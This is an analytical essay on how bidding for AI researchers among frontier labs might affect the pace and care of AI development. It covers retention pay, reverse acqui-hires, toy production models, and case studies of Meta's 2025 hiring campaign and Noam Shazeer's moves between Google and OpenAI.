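# Competition for AI researchers and the race between frontier labs

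## How competition for researchers could speed up an AI race

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They compete for customers, investment, compute (the computing power used to train, test and run models) and researchers. A few have reportedly offered individual researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. Such large offers might speed up the development of more powerful AI, and they might draw people away from AI safety work. They might also have little effect beyond raising some researchers' pay.

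### The employers and the people they want

Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, listed the main bidders for researchers as OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had not yet released a product, and guessed that perhaps a few hundred people in the world could build frontier systems at scale. In China the large employers include ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The people changing jobs there include specialists in computing infrastructure, data engineering and models that handle images, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). A few researchers are also valuable because other good researchers will follow them. Mealha put Mira Murati, who left OpenAI and founded Thinking Machines Lab, in that group.

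These rival companies invest in one another, buy one another's services, rent from the same cloud providers and recruit from the same small pool, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

Much of the bidding is for people who do capabilities work, which is research and engineering intended to make AI systems able to do more. In a notice for a research post in London, OpenAI asked for experience contributing to major training runs and the ability to evaluate and improve model designs independently. Safety work is research and engineering intended to keep AI systems from causing harm or escaping human direction, such as testing whether a model deceives its users. The two are hard to tell apart from outside a lab. In the same notice, OpenAI also asked for people who want to deploy language models safely, but an applicant could want that and still work only on capabilities.

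Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to move faster, or take less care, because rivals might get ahead. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, warned that competition might lead developers to release products sooner and invest less in safety research, whereas a company with few rivals might take more account of the risks. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, observed similar behavior in 43 sessions of a tabletop game in which players run governments and AI companies. The company players generally ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to the governments but often gave it low priority internally, and players of every kind tried to acquire more researchers, compute and data. However, the designers had built the game around a race, so the results are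 better evidence of how people behave once they believe they are in a race than of how much pressure real labs feel to race.

### Offers, retention pay and reverse acqui-hires

Labs compete most directly by making offers to researchers who work elsewhere. Meta's offers in 2025 reportedly reached $300 million over four years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Researchers told Axios that, besides money, they care about how much compute they will get, how much say they will have over what gets built, and whether they can follow their own technical approach. Some want to make money while they can, because they expect AI to take over more of their own work.

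Labs use retention pay to persuade staff to turn such offers down. It often consists of shares that an employee earns over several years and forfeits by leaving early. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, put the cost at about 46% of the company's revenue and interpreted it as an effort to keep people. Filed accounts are more reliable than leaks about individual packages. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, used them to report that the subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff, including £168 million in share awards, up from a total of £60.7 million the year before. The £2.3 million average doesn't show what a researcher costs, because the subsidiary also does commercial work and was growing,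 but it does suggest that very high pay extends well beyond a few star employees.

In a reverse acqui-hire, a company hires a start-up's key staff all at once and usually licenses its technology, without buying the start-up. Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, contrasted this with the older acqui-hire, in which a large firm bought a start-up outright to get its engineers and all the shareholders shared in the proceeds. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost everyone at Inflection AI and paid about $650 million, of which $620 million was for the licence and $30 million for a waiver of legal rights over the mass hiring. Amazon took the founders and much of the engineering team of Adept, whose investors only got back the $414 million they had put in. Google paid $2.7 billion in its deal with the chatbot company Character.AI. Hutchinson quoted a Wall Street Journal report that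 people working on AI at Google did not know what the company would do with the licensed technology, which suggests that Google was paying for the staff. These deals avoid the usual US merger review because control of the start-up does not change hands. In January 2026 the chair of the Federal Trade Commission announced that the agency would scrutinise them, and the senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) then pressed regulators to do so.

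### Four channels

Bidding for researchers could change the pace of AI development, or how careful developers are, through four channels: reallocation, know-how, entry and perceived threat. A single hire can act through all four, but their effects may oppose one another.

Reallocation means that people move to where they produce more. A researcher with an idea for training models more cheaply can do more with it at a lab with plenty of chips to test it on. Vipra and Korinek noted that engineers who improve algorithms and software cut the enormous bill for compute, which is one reason labs pay them so much. Such gains are called algorithmic progress, which lets a model reach the same capability with less compute. If the highest bidder is also the lab where a person would achieve the most, bidding speeds up the field. But the highest bidder may simply have the most cash, and frequent departures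 interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay. A lab that hires many researchers may also lose as many. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, cited a count by People in AI in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

Researchers take know-how with them when they change jobs. Much of what makes a training run succeed is never published, including the data mix, the order of the steps, the tricks that worked and the expensive ones that didn't. Chinese researchers call this a recipe, and according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, it is what their employers are really paying for. When a researcher leaves, the new lab gains the recipe, and the old lab usually keeps most of it through the colleagues who stay but loses exclusive use. Gaps between labs therefore narrow while the whole field improves. Some know-how spreads before anyone changes jobs, because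 candidates talk in interviews.

High pay can also draw new people into frontier research. Vipra and Korinek expected little of this in the short run, because expertise takes years to acquire, though they observed that labs were already hiring engineers with no AI background and training them. Labs can also recruit people who need little further training. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026) cites a count by The Atlantic of more than 80 professors whom Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had hired from American universities over several years. Some came from mathematics and physics, and others from philosophy and economics, so not all of them will be doing capabilities work. The government also loses recruits, since a specialist who can expect tens of millions of dollars has little financial reason to take a public post. All this adds to the labs' total research effort, at least for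 now, but it may leave the field with fewer new researchers later, because the professors were also training the next generation.

Bids for researchers can speed up a race by increasing the threat that rival labs perceive. 宁 argued that buyers price a researcher by what they would lose if a competitor hired the person, so the price reflects fear as well as expected output. 钟 reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared Meta's recruiting to a home robbery in an internal memo. A lab that feels threatened in this way might bring a release forward or shorten its testing. So might a lab that infers from a rival's spending that the rival expects a breakthrough soon. This can happen even when nobody changes jobs. Retention pay, for instance, keeps people and their know-how where they are, but it can still leave everyone more convinced that they are in a race.

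### Two labs and twenty researchers

Suppose a lab's research output equals the square root of its number of researchers. A lab of 100 produces 10 units and a lab of 400 produces 20, so quadrupling the staff only doubles the output. The exact formula is invented, but diminishing returns are plausible because, as a lab grows, people duplicate one another's work and queue for the same chips. Comparing a move of 20 researchers between labs of equal size with a move of 20 from a larger lab to a smaller one helps separate effects that are easy to confuse.

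| | Researchers | Total output | Leading lab's output | Gap between labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal labs, before | 100 and 100 | 20.00 | 10.00 | 0 |
| Equal labs, after | 120 and 80 | 19.90 | 10.95 | 2.01 |
| Unequal labs, before | 100 and 60 | 17.75 | 10.00 | 2.25 |
| Unequal labs, after | 80 and 80 | 17.89 | 8.94 | 0 |

When one of two equal labs hires researchers from the other, total research slows by half a percent, but the hiring lab speeds up by almost a tenth and pulls ahead. When a smaller lab hires from a larger one, total research speeds up slightly, because each person adds more in a lab of 60 people than in a lab of 100. The world's best lab is then about a tenth slower than before, and the smaller lab has caught up with it.

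So "the bidding sped up AI" could mean that research got faster overall, that it got faster at the frontier, or that the race got closer. In this example, no transfer does all three. The three effects matter for safety in different ways. A faster frontier leaves less time to prepare for the next level of capability. A closer race may make each lab more reluctant to stop and test, even if neither is moving especially fast. Faster research overall matters most if results spread between labs.

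The same numbers suggest why a lab might pay a great deal for people whose move adds nothing to the field. The transfer between equal labs changes the total by 0.1 and the gap by 2, and a lab that cares about its position will base its bid on the change in the gap.

Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result for total output, though. If the 20 researchers who move bring know-how that makes the hiring lab 1% more productive, the total ends up slightly above 20. The move would also raise the total if the hiring lab's compute already made its staff 11% more productive than the other lab's. And if 20 newcomers entered from outside, ten to each of the equal labs, the total would rise to about 20.98, a change roughly ten times as large as the loss from the reshuffle. Reallocation by itself may therefore have a weak effect on overall speed, and know-how and entry stronger ones. The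 formula leaves out perceived threat, because that affects how careful the labs are. It also treats researchers as interchangeable, although the size of the offers implies that the labs don't see them that way.

### What the cases have to settle

Assessing a hiring campaign means asking whether AI development went faster than it would have without the campaign, and in which of those senses. A better model from the hiring lab is weak evidence, because labs that hire many researchers are often buying more chips too. Stronger evidence would be that the lab improved by more than its extra compute could explain while the labs that lost staff kept their pace. For a single famous researcher, one can compare a lab's results before the person left, after they left, and, where it happened, after they returned. Even then, colleagues might have come up with the researcher's ideas a few months later.

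There is more specific evidence when know-how moves between labs. If a lab starts using an unpublished method soon after hiring someone who worked on it elsewhere, that person probably brought it. If several labs adopt the method at about the same time, the source is more likely a paper or an idea already common in the field.

Finding out whether bidding for researchers reduces safety work requires knowing what they worked on before and after they moved, and whether their old lab replaced them. The employer's name is a poor guide, because a safety researcher who joins another lab's safety team is still doing safety work, and a capabilities researcher hired by a lab with a reputation for caution still works on capabilities.

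Pay is harder to interpret. A lab might make an enormous offer because it believes that advanced AI is close and that the winner will take most of the gains, or simply because it expects the hire to be worth the money. 宁 reported headhunters' reasoning that a frontier training run can cost over $100 million, so one person who improves the method can repay a very large salary. Only an offer too big for that calculation to justify, or some other action that would be foolish unless the belief were true, would distinguish the two explanations. Evidence that a perceived threat changed a lab's plans would be a dated decision, such as an earlier release or a shorter round of testing, that documents or testimony tie to a rival's hiring. An angry memo shows alarm, but people can be alarmed without changing their plans.

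Proposals to restrain hiring have to be judged by their effect on each channel. If the courts allowed labs to agree not to recruit each other's staff, the agreement would slow the spread of know-how, but every lab could still hire professors and students. It would also keep the leader's researchers at the leading lab. In the example with unequal labs, this keeps the frontier moving at a rate of 10, while open bidding would slow it to 8.94.

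## Whether Meta's 2025 hiring campaign sped up AI development

Meta began its hiring campaign because it had fallen behind. In April 2025 it released its Llama 4 models to a lukewarm reception, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started asking outsiders for advice. One of them was Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models. By the two men's own account, summarised in *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), Wang sent Zuckerberg a long memo after a phone call, setting out what he would do in his position. Its first principle was "talent density", the idea that a lab needs a few very good people rather than a large staff, and its second was a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was ready to rebuild the team and wanted someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs.

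### Building the lab

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, and Wang moved to Meta with key members of his team. The deal worked much like a reverse acqui-hire, except that Meta also got a stake in the company. Meta then agreed to acquire a venture capital firm before hiring its two founders, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The founders were Nat Friedman, who had run the software platform GitHub, and Daniel Gross, who had run Safe Superintelligence. At the end of the month Zuckerberg announced a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a memo. Axios said the memo listed eleven other star hires.

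Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. Fortune (2025) reported that he kept a "literal list" of the people he wanted and met candidates at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* described him visiting some candidates at their homes, occasionally with homemade soup. Meta soon had at least 16 scientists and engineers from rivals including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Apple. Ten came from OpenAI, among them Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. Google lost Jack Rae, a technical lead for pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training a model. Apple lost Ruoming Pang, the head of its work on foundation models. Meta also hired Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI. Nearly all the work these recruits had done was on AI capabilities.

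Other researchers turned down Meta's offers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his researchers that Meta had missed its top choices and had to go far down its list. Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, but Axios also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Meta's poor record in generative AI had made some candidates hesitate, and at least one senior researcher declined the post of chief scientist.

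### How large the offers were

The best-known pay figure, $300 million over four years, comes from a WIRED report that relied on unnamed sources. According to OODA Loop's *Here’s What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent*, those sources said Meta had made at least ten extremely high offers to OpenAI staff, with more than $100 million in the first year and first-year shares that vested immediately. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called such statements false and said people had misrepresented the company's pay packages.

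The $100 million figure has better support, because people at both companies spoke about it. Altman said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of that size. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, reportedly told employees that $100 million was the total compensation offered to some new hires, and that only a small number of leadership roles came with a premium. So Meta disputed the form of the payment and how many people could get it, but not that a few packages were that large.

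Most of the other large figures come only from press reports. Bloomberg put Pang's package at $200 million over several years. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a package with bonuses worth $1.5 billion, though he joined Meta a few months later. WIRED reported that Meta made offers of $200 million to $1 billion to other staff at the start-up. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company had made offers there but said the details were wrong, according to Wccftech's *Mark Zuckerberg’s $1 Billion Offer To Poach Talent From Ex-OpenAI CTO’s AI*.

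Many recruits will also collect less than the headline value of their packages. Bloomberg reported that Meta usually ties share grants to performance and may spread them over more than four years. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, none of the recruits from OpenAI had been offered $300 million. It seems safe to say that a few leaders got packages of around $100 million or more, and that typical offers were well below the headline sums.

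### How rivals responded

OpenAI responded mainly with money. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that executives were "recalibrating" pay. The company later gave new employees their stock options on a faster schedule and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. Apple declined to match Meta's offer to Pang. Elon Musk called Meta's offers "insane", and his company xAI hired more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta. Microsoft hired more than 20 people from Google.

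Pay was already rising before Meta's campaign. OpenAI's stock compensation grew more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion. The 2025 awards described earlier add up to roughly $6 billion, about a third more. Some of that increase reflects a larger staff, and some would have happened without Meta. The campaign probably raised pay most for the few dozen people Meta wanted to hire, and for colleagues who could plausibly claim that Meta would try to hire them next.

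These responses are also the best available evidence of how seriously rival labs took the campaign. They show that OpenAI was worried enough to change how it paid people, but not that it released a model sooner or cut back on testing. A lab that can keep its researchers by offering them shares has less reason to do either.

### Inside Meta

Within weeks of the new lab's start, at least two researchers had returned to OpenAI. Some longer-serving staff reportedly resented earning a small fraction of what the newcomers did. In August 2025 Meta divided the lab into four groups, and in October it cut about 600 jobs there but spared the new group that trained its largest models. Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's older AI research laboratory, left to start a company. This turnover helps explain why Meta lost about as many research scientists in a year as it hired.

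Tulloch stayed at Meta for roughly a year. He left in September 2026, after delaying his departure until the company had launched its new assistant, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). Meta was still hiring from its rivals at the time. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported that Metz had gone from OpenAI to Thinking Machines Lab, back to OpenAI, and then to Meta. Each move gave his new employer a researcher without adding one to the field.

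Meta may be able to tolerate losing a researcher after a year. If Tulloch mainly helped rebuild how Meta trains models, the company keeps most of that work after he leaves. High turnover is a worse sign for a lab that depends on a few people continuing to have new ideas.

### Meta's models before and after

Meta released the new lab's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on models from many developers, combines the results in a score called the Intelligence Index. Maverick, the larger of the first two Llama 4 models, scored 18 at its release. Muse Spark scored 52, behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark*, 2026).

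That comparison overstates the gain. Unlike Maverick, Muse Spark is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Other labs had been releasing reasoning models since September 2024. Meta would have gained a lot by adopting the technique, even without Wei, Chung and the other recruits who already knew how to use it.

Artificial Analysis also replaces tests in the index that have become too easy, so Muse Spark's score had fallen from 52 to 43 by July although the model was the same. Comparing Meta's score with the highest score on the same version of the index is more informative. The figures below for July to September 2026 come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). Those for mid-October come from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). The last row combines the leading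 score in Artificial Analysis (2026), which introduced a new version of the index in late October, with Meta's score in Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36 on the Intelligence* (2026).

| 2026 | Meta's model | Meta's score | Leading score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 61 | 7 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 66 | 4 |
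| Mid-October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 | 2 |
| November, new index | Muse Wonder | 44 | 58 | 14 |

Meta seemed to be closing in on the leaders each month until mid-October, but the new index placed it much further behind. Part of the jump in the last row comes from the switch to Muse Wonder, which is weaker than Muse Wonder Full, but Muse Wonder Full also did badly. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the new index and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50, so Meta's best model was at least 8 points behind the leader, compared with 2 points two weeks earlier. Muse Spark 1.3, which Artificial Analysis covered in September under a headline saying that Meta had reached the frontier, now scores 37. The median for comparable models is 44, according to Artificial Analysis' regularly updated page *Muse Spark 1.3*.

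The new version contains harder tests, and 60% of it relies on questions or answers that developers cannot see. Meta may have tuned its models to the older, more public tests. The easier tests may also have hidden real differences, because all the good models score near the top. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the change, since the lead over the best open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, also widened, from 3 points to 12. Either way, the new index is the better guide to how far behind Meta was.

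The Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, gives a similar result for the spring. Muse Spark scored 154 when the top score was 158, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Meta's Muse Spark Scores 154 on Epoch AI's Index*. Epoch AI estimated that the best models had been improving by 14 points a year, so the 4-point gap represents about three and a half months of progress.

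In about a year, Meta therefore went from being uncompetitive to being a few months behind the leaders. It's hard to say how much of that progress required nine-figure offers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, scored 46 on the new index, 2 points above Muse Wonder, even though Moonshot has a small fraction of Meta's money.

### Whether the labs that lost people slowed down

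OpenAI lost more people to the first wave of hiring than any other lab, so a slowdown should be easiest to see there. Its GPT-5.4 was ahead of Muse Spark in April 2026. Its best model was one point behind the leader on the Intelligence Index in July, as was GPT-6 Astra in October. These results suggest that the departures did not badly damage OpenAI. The ten researchers who left were a small part of its staff, and those who stayed knew most of what they knew.

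A smaller effect could still have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's models set most of the records on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and April 2025, while Anthropic's were narrowly ahead on the Intelligence Index for much of 2026. OpenAI's loss of ten good researchers might have contributed to this shift, but so might Anthropic's research, compute or choice of products, and these causes can't be separated using the scores.

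Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat Muse Spark in April, and its Gemini 4 Argon was ahead of both Muse Wonder models in October. Meta's hiring is more likely to have done real harm to Apple, which lost the person in charge of its foundation models and chose not to bid for him. But Apple was not near the frontier beforehand, so a setback there would hardly affect how soon the most capable AI arrives.

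Progress at the frontier shows no obvious change of pace. Epoch AI found that the best scores had risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored about 147 in April 2025, and the top score a year later was 158. That 11-point gain is somewhat below the trend, but Epoch AI's range for o3 runs from about 145 to 149, so the difference may be noise. If Meta's campaign had greatly sped up or badly disrupted the best labs, the line would probably have bent, but an effect of a month or so would be too small to see.

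In the earlier example of unequal labs, the smaller lab caught up and the leader slowed down. The gap between Meta and the leading labs did narrow, but the leaders didn't visibly slow down, perhaps because the labs that lost people replaced them quickly, or because growing compute made up for the loss.

### The effect of Meta's chips

The main difficulty in crediting the recruits is that Meta was also buying far more compute. Its capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025, and it expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026. The increase alone is four to five times what Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI. Much of this money goes on chips and buildings that were not ready in time for Muse Spark, and Meta also needs computers to run its advertising and social networks. But the extra compute clearly helped the later models. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that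 draws about a gigawatt of power, and Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributed the series' better performance on unfamiliar tasks to "larger, stronger base models".

One piece of evidence suggests that Meta's progress came from its researchers and not only from more chips. *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins* reports Meta's claim that Muse Spark matched Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, and attributes the saving to changes in the model's design, the optimisation method and the choice of data. Extra chips cannot explain that saving. However, the figure is Meta's own estimate, and it compares the new model with one that had done poorly. Other labs also learned to train models with less compute that year, and Meta could have picked up some of their methods from published papers. Estimating fairly what the recruits added would require knowing what Meta's old team could have achieved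 by April 2026 with the same chips, which nobody knows.

Meta's hiring and its spending on compute may not be separate causes. Zuckerberg recalled discussing a cheque of $100 billion or $200 billion in late 2025 and asking Wang whether he was sure it would work. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, repeatedly took Wang aside to warn him that failure would be financially disastrous. If the new team gave Zuckerberg the confidence to spend that much, some of the compute was a result of the hiring campaign. Spending on compute also helps with hiring, because researchers prefer to join a lab that can promise them chips.

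The recruits' pay is small compared with Meta's capital spending. Even if all 16 early recruits had received $100 million in their first year, which is surely too high, the total would have been $1.6 billion, or about 2% of Meta's capital spending in 2025. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* similarly called high salaries rational for companies that spend tens of billions on data centres.

### A new competitor, or the same researchers at higher pay

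Some observers think the campaign brought a serious competitor back into the field. Fortune (2026) wrote that Muse Spark seemed to return Meta to the AI race, provided that outside tests confirmed its results, which they mostly did. Meta then released three more versions in five months at low prices. The September version cost $0.55 per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with $0.95 for the OpenAI model with the same score. *Meta Sparks A Price War* described Meta as newly positioned as a low-cost, high-value competitor. Customers benefit from this, but when cheap models of nearly the same quality are available, other labs also lose more by delaying a release.

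The opposing view is that Meta mostly spent a lot of money moving the same researchers between labs. The hiring itself fits this view very well. Almost all the researchers named in reports already worked at well-equipped labs, so few were new to frontier research. Departures offset arrivals, and rivals replaced the researchers they lost by recruiting from one another.

Meta's 2025 hiring campaign hardly changed the number of researchers at frontier labs. Its clearest effect on the race was to put another well-funded lab close behind the leaders. Meta already had the chips and the money when it produced the disappointing Llama 4, which is the best reason to think the new researchers mattered. The campaign probably sped up Meta by at least several months, but it had little or no effect on the most capable models through 2026.

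Meta also began to share less. It had released the weights of its Llama models, the learned numbers that let anyone run and modify a model. Muse Spark was its first frontier model released without public weights, and both versions of Muse Wonder are proprietary. Researchers elsewhere could study and build on Llama 4 for free, although it was a weak model, but they can't do the same with the best models from the expensive new team.

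## Noam Shazeer's moves and how much a few researchers matter

Meta hired many researchers at once while buying far more chips, so its models are weak evidence of how much any one recruit mattered. Noam Shazeer's moves are a better test because few researchers are more highly regarded, and since 2021 he has left Google, come back and left again.

Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and moved to its AI research group in 2012. In 2017 he and seven colleagues published *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. In 2021 he pushed Google to launch a chatbot called Meena but couldn't get approval, according to 虎嗅网's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026). He and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, left and founded Character.AI. Google brought both men back in August 2024 and made Shazeer a co-lead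 of Gemini, its main family of models.

In June 2026 Shazeer moved to OpenAI, the same week that John Jumper, who had led Google DeepMind's work on predicting protein structures, left for Anthropic. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since the company began and that it "only took 10 years" (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). Shazeer now leads OpenAI's research on architecture, the design of neural networks.

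### How Google bought back a researcher

The 2024 deal was a reverse acqui-hire. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Google took a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's language models and hired its two founders and 30 members of its research team, out of roughly 130 employees.

Most of the licence fee went to the shareholders. A report carried by OODA Loop put the fee at $3 billion, with about $2.5 billion set aside to buy them out. PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Spent $2.7 Billion to Rehire Character.AI Founder* cites the Wall Street Journal for the more familiar figure of $2.7 billion. Investors got $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the company's last funding round. Shazeer owned 30% to 40% of the company and stood to make $750 million to $1 billion.

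Google's $2.7 billion paid for more than Shazeer, though people often treat it as his price alone. Other shareholders received more than half of the buyout, and 31 other people also moved to Google. Google insiders did tell the Journal that getting Shazeer and his senior staff back was the biggest factor in the price, as Quartz reported. Divided among everyone who moved, the sum comes to about $84 million each, close to what Meta offered a few leaders a year later. Google could have made Shazeer an ordinary job offer for less, but that would have left the investors with a company that had lost its founders, and probably with a grievance against Google.

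Sisco (2025) reported in May, in *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots*, that the US Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured its agreement with Character.AI to avoid a formal merger review. The department can challenge a deal that harms competition even if the companies didn't have to submit it for review. Google replied that it has no ownership stake in Character.AI, which remains a separate company. The investigation was then at an early stage, and nobody had accused Google of wrongdoing.

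What happened at Character.AI shows why a regulator might care. The company kept its chatbots but stopped developing its own models and switched to open ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1. The market therefore lost an independent model developer, as it might have in a merger. Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau reported in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* that the company was discussing a sale with potential buyers a year after the founders left. Character.AI was never at the frontier, and it might have given up training models anyway, since good ones were becoming available for free. But the deal strengthened a very large lab at the expense of a small one, the opposite of what Meta's campaign did to the field.

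### Google with and without Shazeer

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Shazeer was away from Google, and Google then had to catch up. Losing him is unlikely to be why Google fell behind, because in 2021 it had both Shazeer and a working chatbot, Meena, and chose not to release the chatbot. Google's delay came at least partly from a product decision, which no researcher could have fixed with better ideas.

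Gemini improved after Shazeer returned to Google, and he was widely credited with helping it close the gap with ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?*. But he shared the leadership of a project that also had Google's chips, its data and a very large staff, and Google would have had a strong reason to hurry without him. He may have mattered a great deal, but Gemini might also have improved if he hadn't returned.

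Shazeer's second departure should eventually be more informative about how much a few researchers matter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon trailed the leaders in October 2026, but he had left only four months earlier, and Google had probably settled much of the model's design before he left. He is also unlikely to have contributed much to OpenAI's models from the same autumn, because labs test a new architecture in small experiments before risking a large training run on it.

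Shazeer called leaving a difficult decision but said little about his reasons. 虎嗅网 blamed Google's bureaucracy. It said that new conversational products still had to pass months of reviews by several departments, and that Google had deleted some of Shazeer's internal posts and restricted what he could say. If that's right, Google spent billions to get him back without changing much of what had driven him away.

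Shazeer's most valuable known ideas were available to every lab before OpenAI hired him. Welcoming him, OpenAI's Mark Chen singled out his work on the Transformer, on efficient ways of generating text, and on mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network runs for each piece of text. Google's researchers published the Transformer, and OpenAI built the GPT series on it without employing him. By hiring him, OpenAI gets his future ideas and his judgement about which experiments are worth running, and his past papers are only a rough guide to either.

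### How many people set the pace

The claim that a few hundred people set the pace of frontier AI combines two ideas: that only a few hundred people know how to build a frontier model, and that progress would slow a lot without them. Mealha's figure, quoted earlier, was a guess about how many people have that knowledge, and it doesn't follow that all of them are hard to replace.

The number also depends heavily on whom one counts. Some observers of the Chinese industry count only people who have led pretraining, which is a very short list. Zuckerberg's list contained the people he wanted to hire, so it reflected reputation as well as ability. "A few hundred" has to mean something like the people who could plan a large training run and work out what to do when it went wrong, rather than everyone who does research at a frontier lab, since Meta alone hired nearly 800 research scientists in a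 year.

By contrast, Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000 authors. Many of them prepared data, wrote software for the chips or tested the finished models, and Google could have replaced most of them individually without much delay. But a mistake in any of these jobs can make a large training run fail, and a brilliant architect can't do all of them.

Credit is hard to assign even for the Transformer paper, which had only eight authors. The paper says that they contributed equally and are listed in random order. It credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace the older recurrent networks with a model built on attention, the mechanism by which a network determines which other words matter to the one it is processing. It credits Shazeer with the particular forms of attention that the model uses. Without Shazeer, the Transformer would probably still have been invented,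 though it might have been worse or come later.

If other people would have had the same idea four months later, its discoverer sped up the field by four months at most, however important the idea was. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. In January 2025, the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot both published methods for training models to reason in a similar way. Their rediscovery wasn't entirely independent, because they knew it could be done, which makes a search much easier. Still, OpenAI's secrecy delayed its competitors by only a few months.

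Large labs have also coped well with losing their leaders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, announced her departure that September. OpenAI still set most of the records on Epoch AI's index until April 2025, though some of those models drew on work done before the two left, which weakens this evidence. Character.AI, which had far fewer people to take over, gave up model development as soon as its founders left.

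A few hundred people probably make most of the important technical decisions at the frontier. When one of them leaves a large lab, the others remain, so the lab seems to lose only weeks or months of progress. The loss would be much greater if they all stopped work at once, but no hiring campaign causes that.

### Combining people and compute

How much a researcher matters also depends on whether a lab can use people in place of chips. Economists often describe two inputs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let K be the compute a lab uses for research and L the research labour. Research effort F is then

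F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute, and the elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, people and compute are substitutes, and a lab short of chips can compensate with more or better researchers. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how much the other can add. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). When σ is 0, only the scarcer input counts, so a lab with too few chips gains nothing from another researcher.

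Suppose a lab starts with 100 units each of K and L, and γ is 0.5. If σ is 2, F is the square of the average of √K and √L. If σ is 0.5, F is 2KL/(K+L).

| Research labour | Compute | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 94.9 | 94.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 145.7 | 133.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 433.1 | 181.8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3,025 | 198.0 |
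| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The top row could describe a lab that loses either ten ordinary researchers or one person who does the work of ten. Either way, the lab loses about 5% of its research effort, and σ makes almost no difference. To value Shazeer, one would need to know how many ordinary researchers' work he does, and the formula doesn't give that number.

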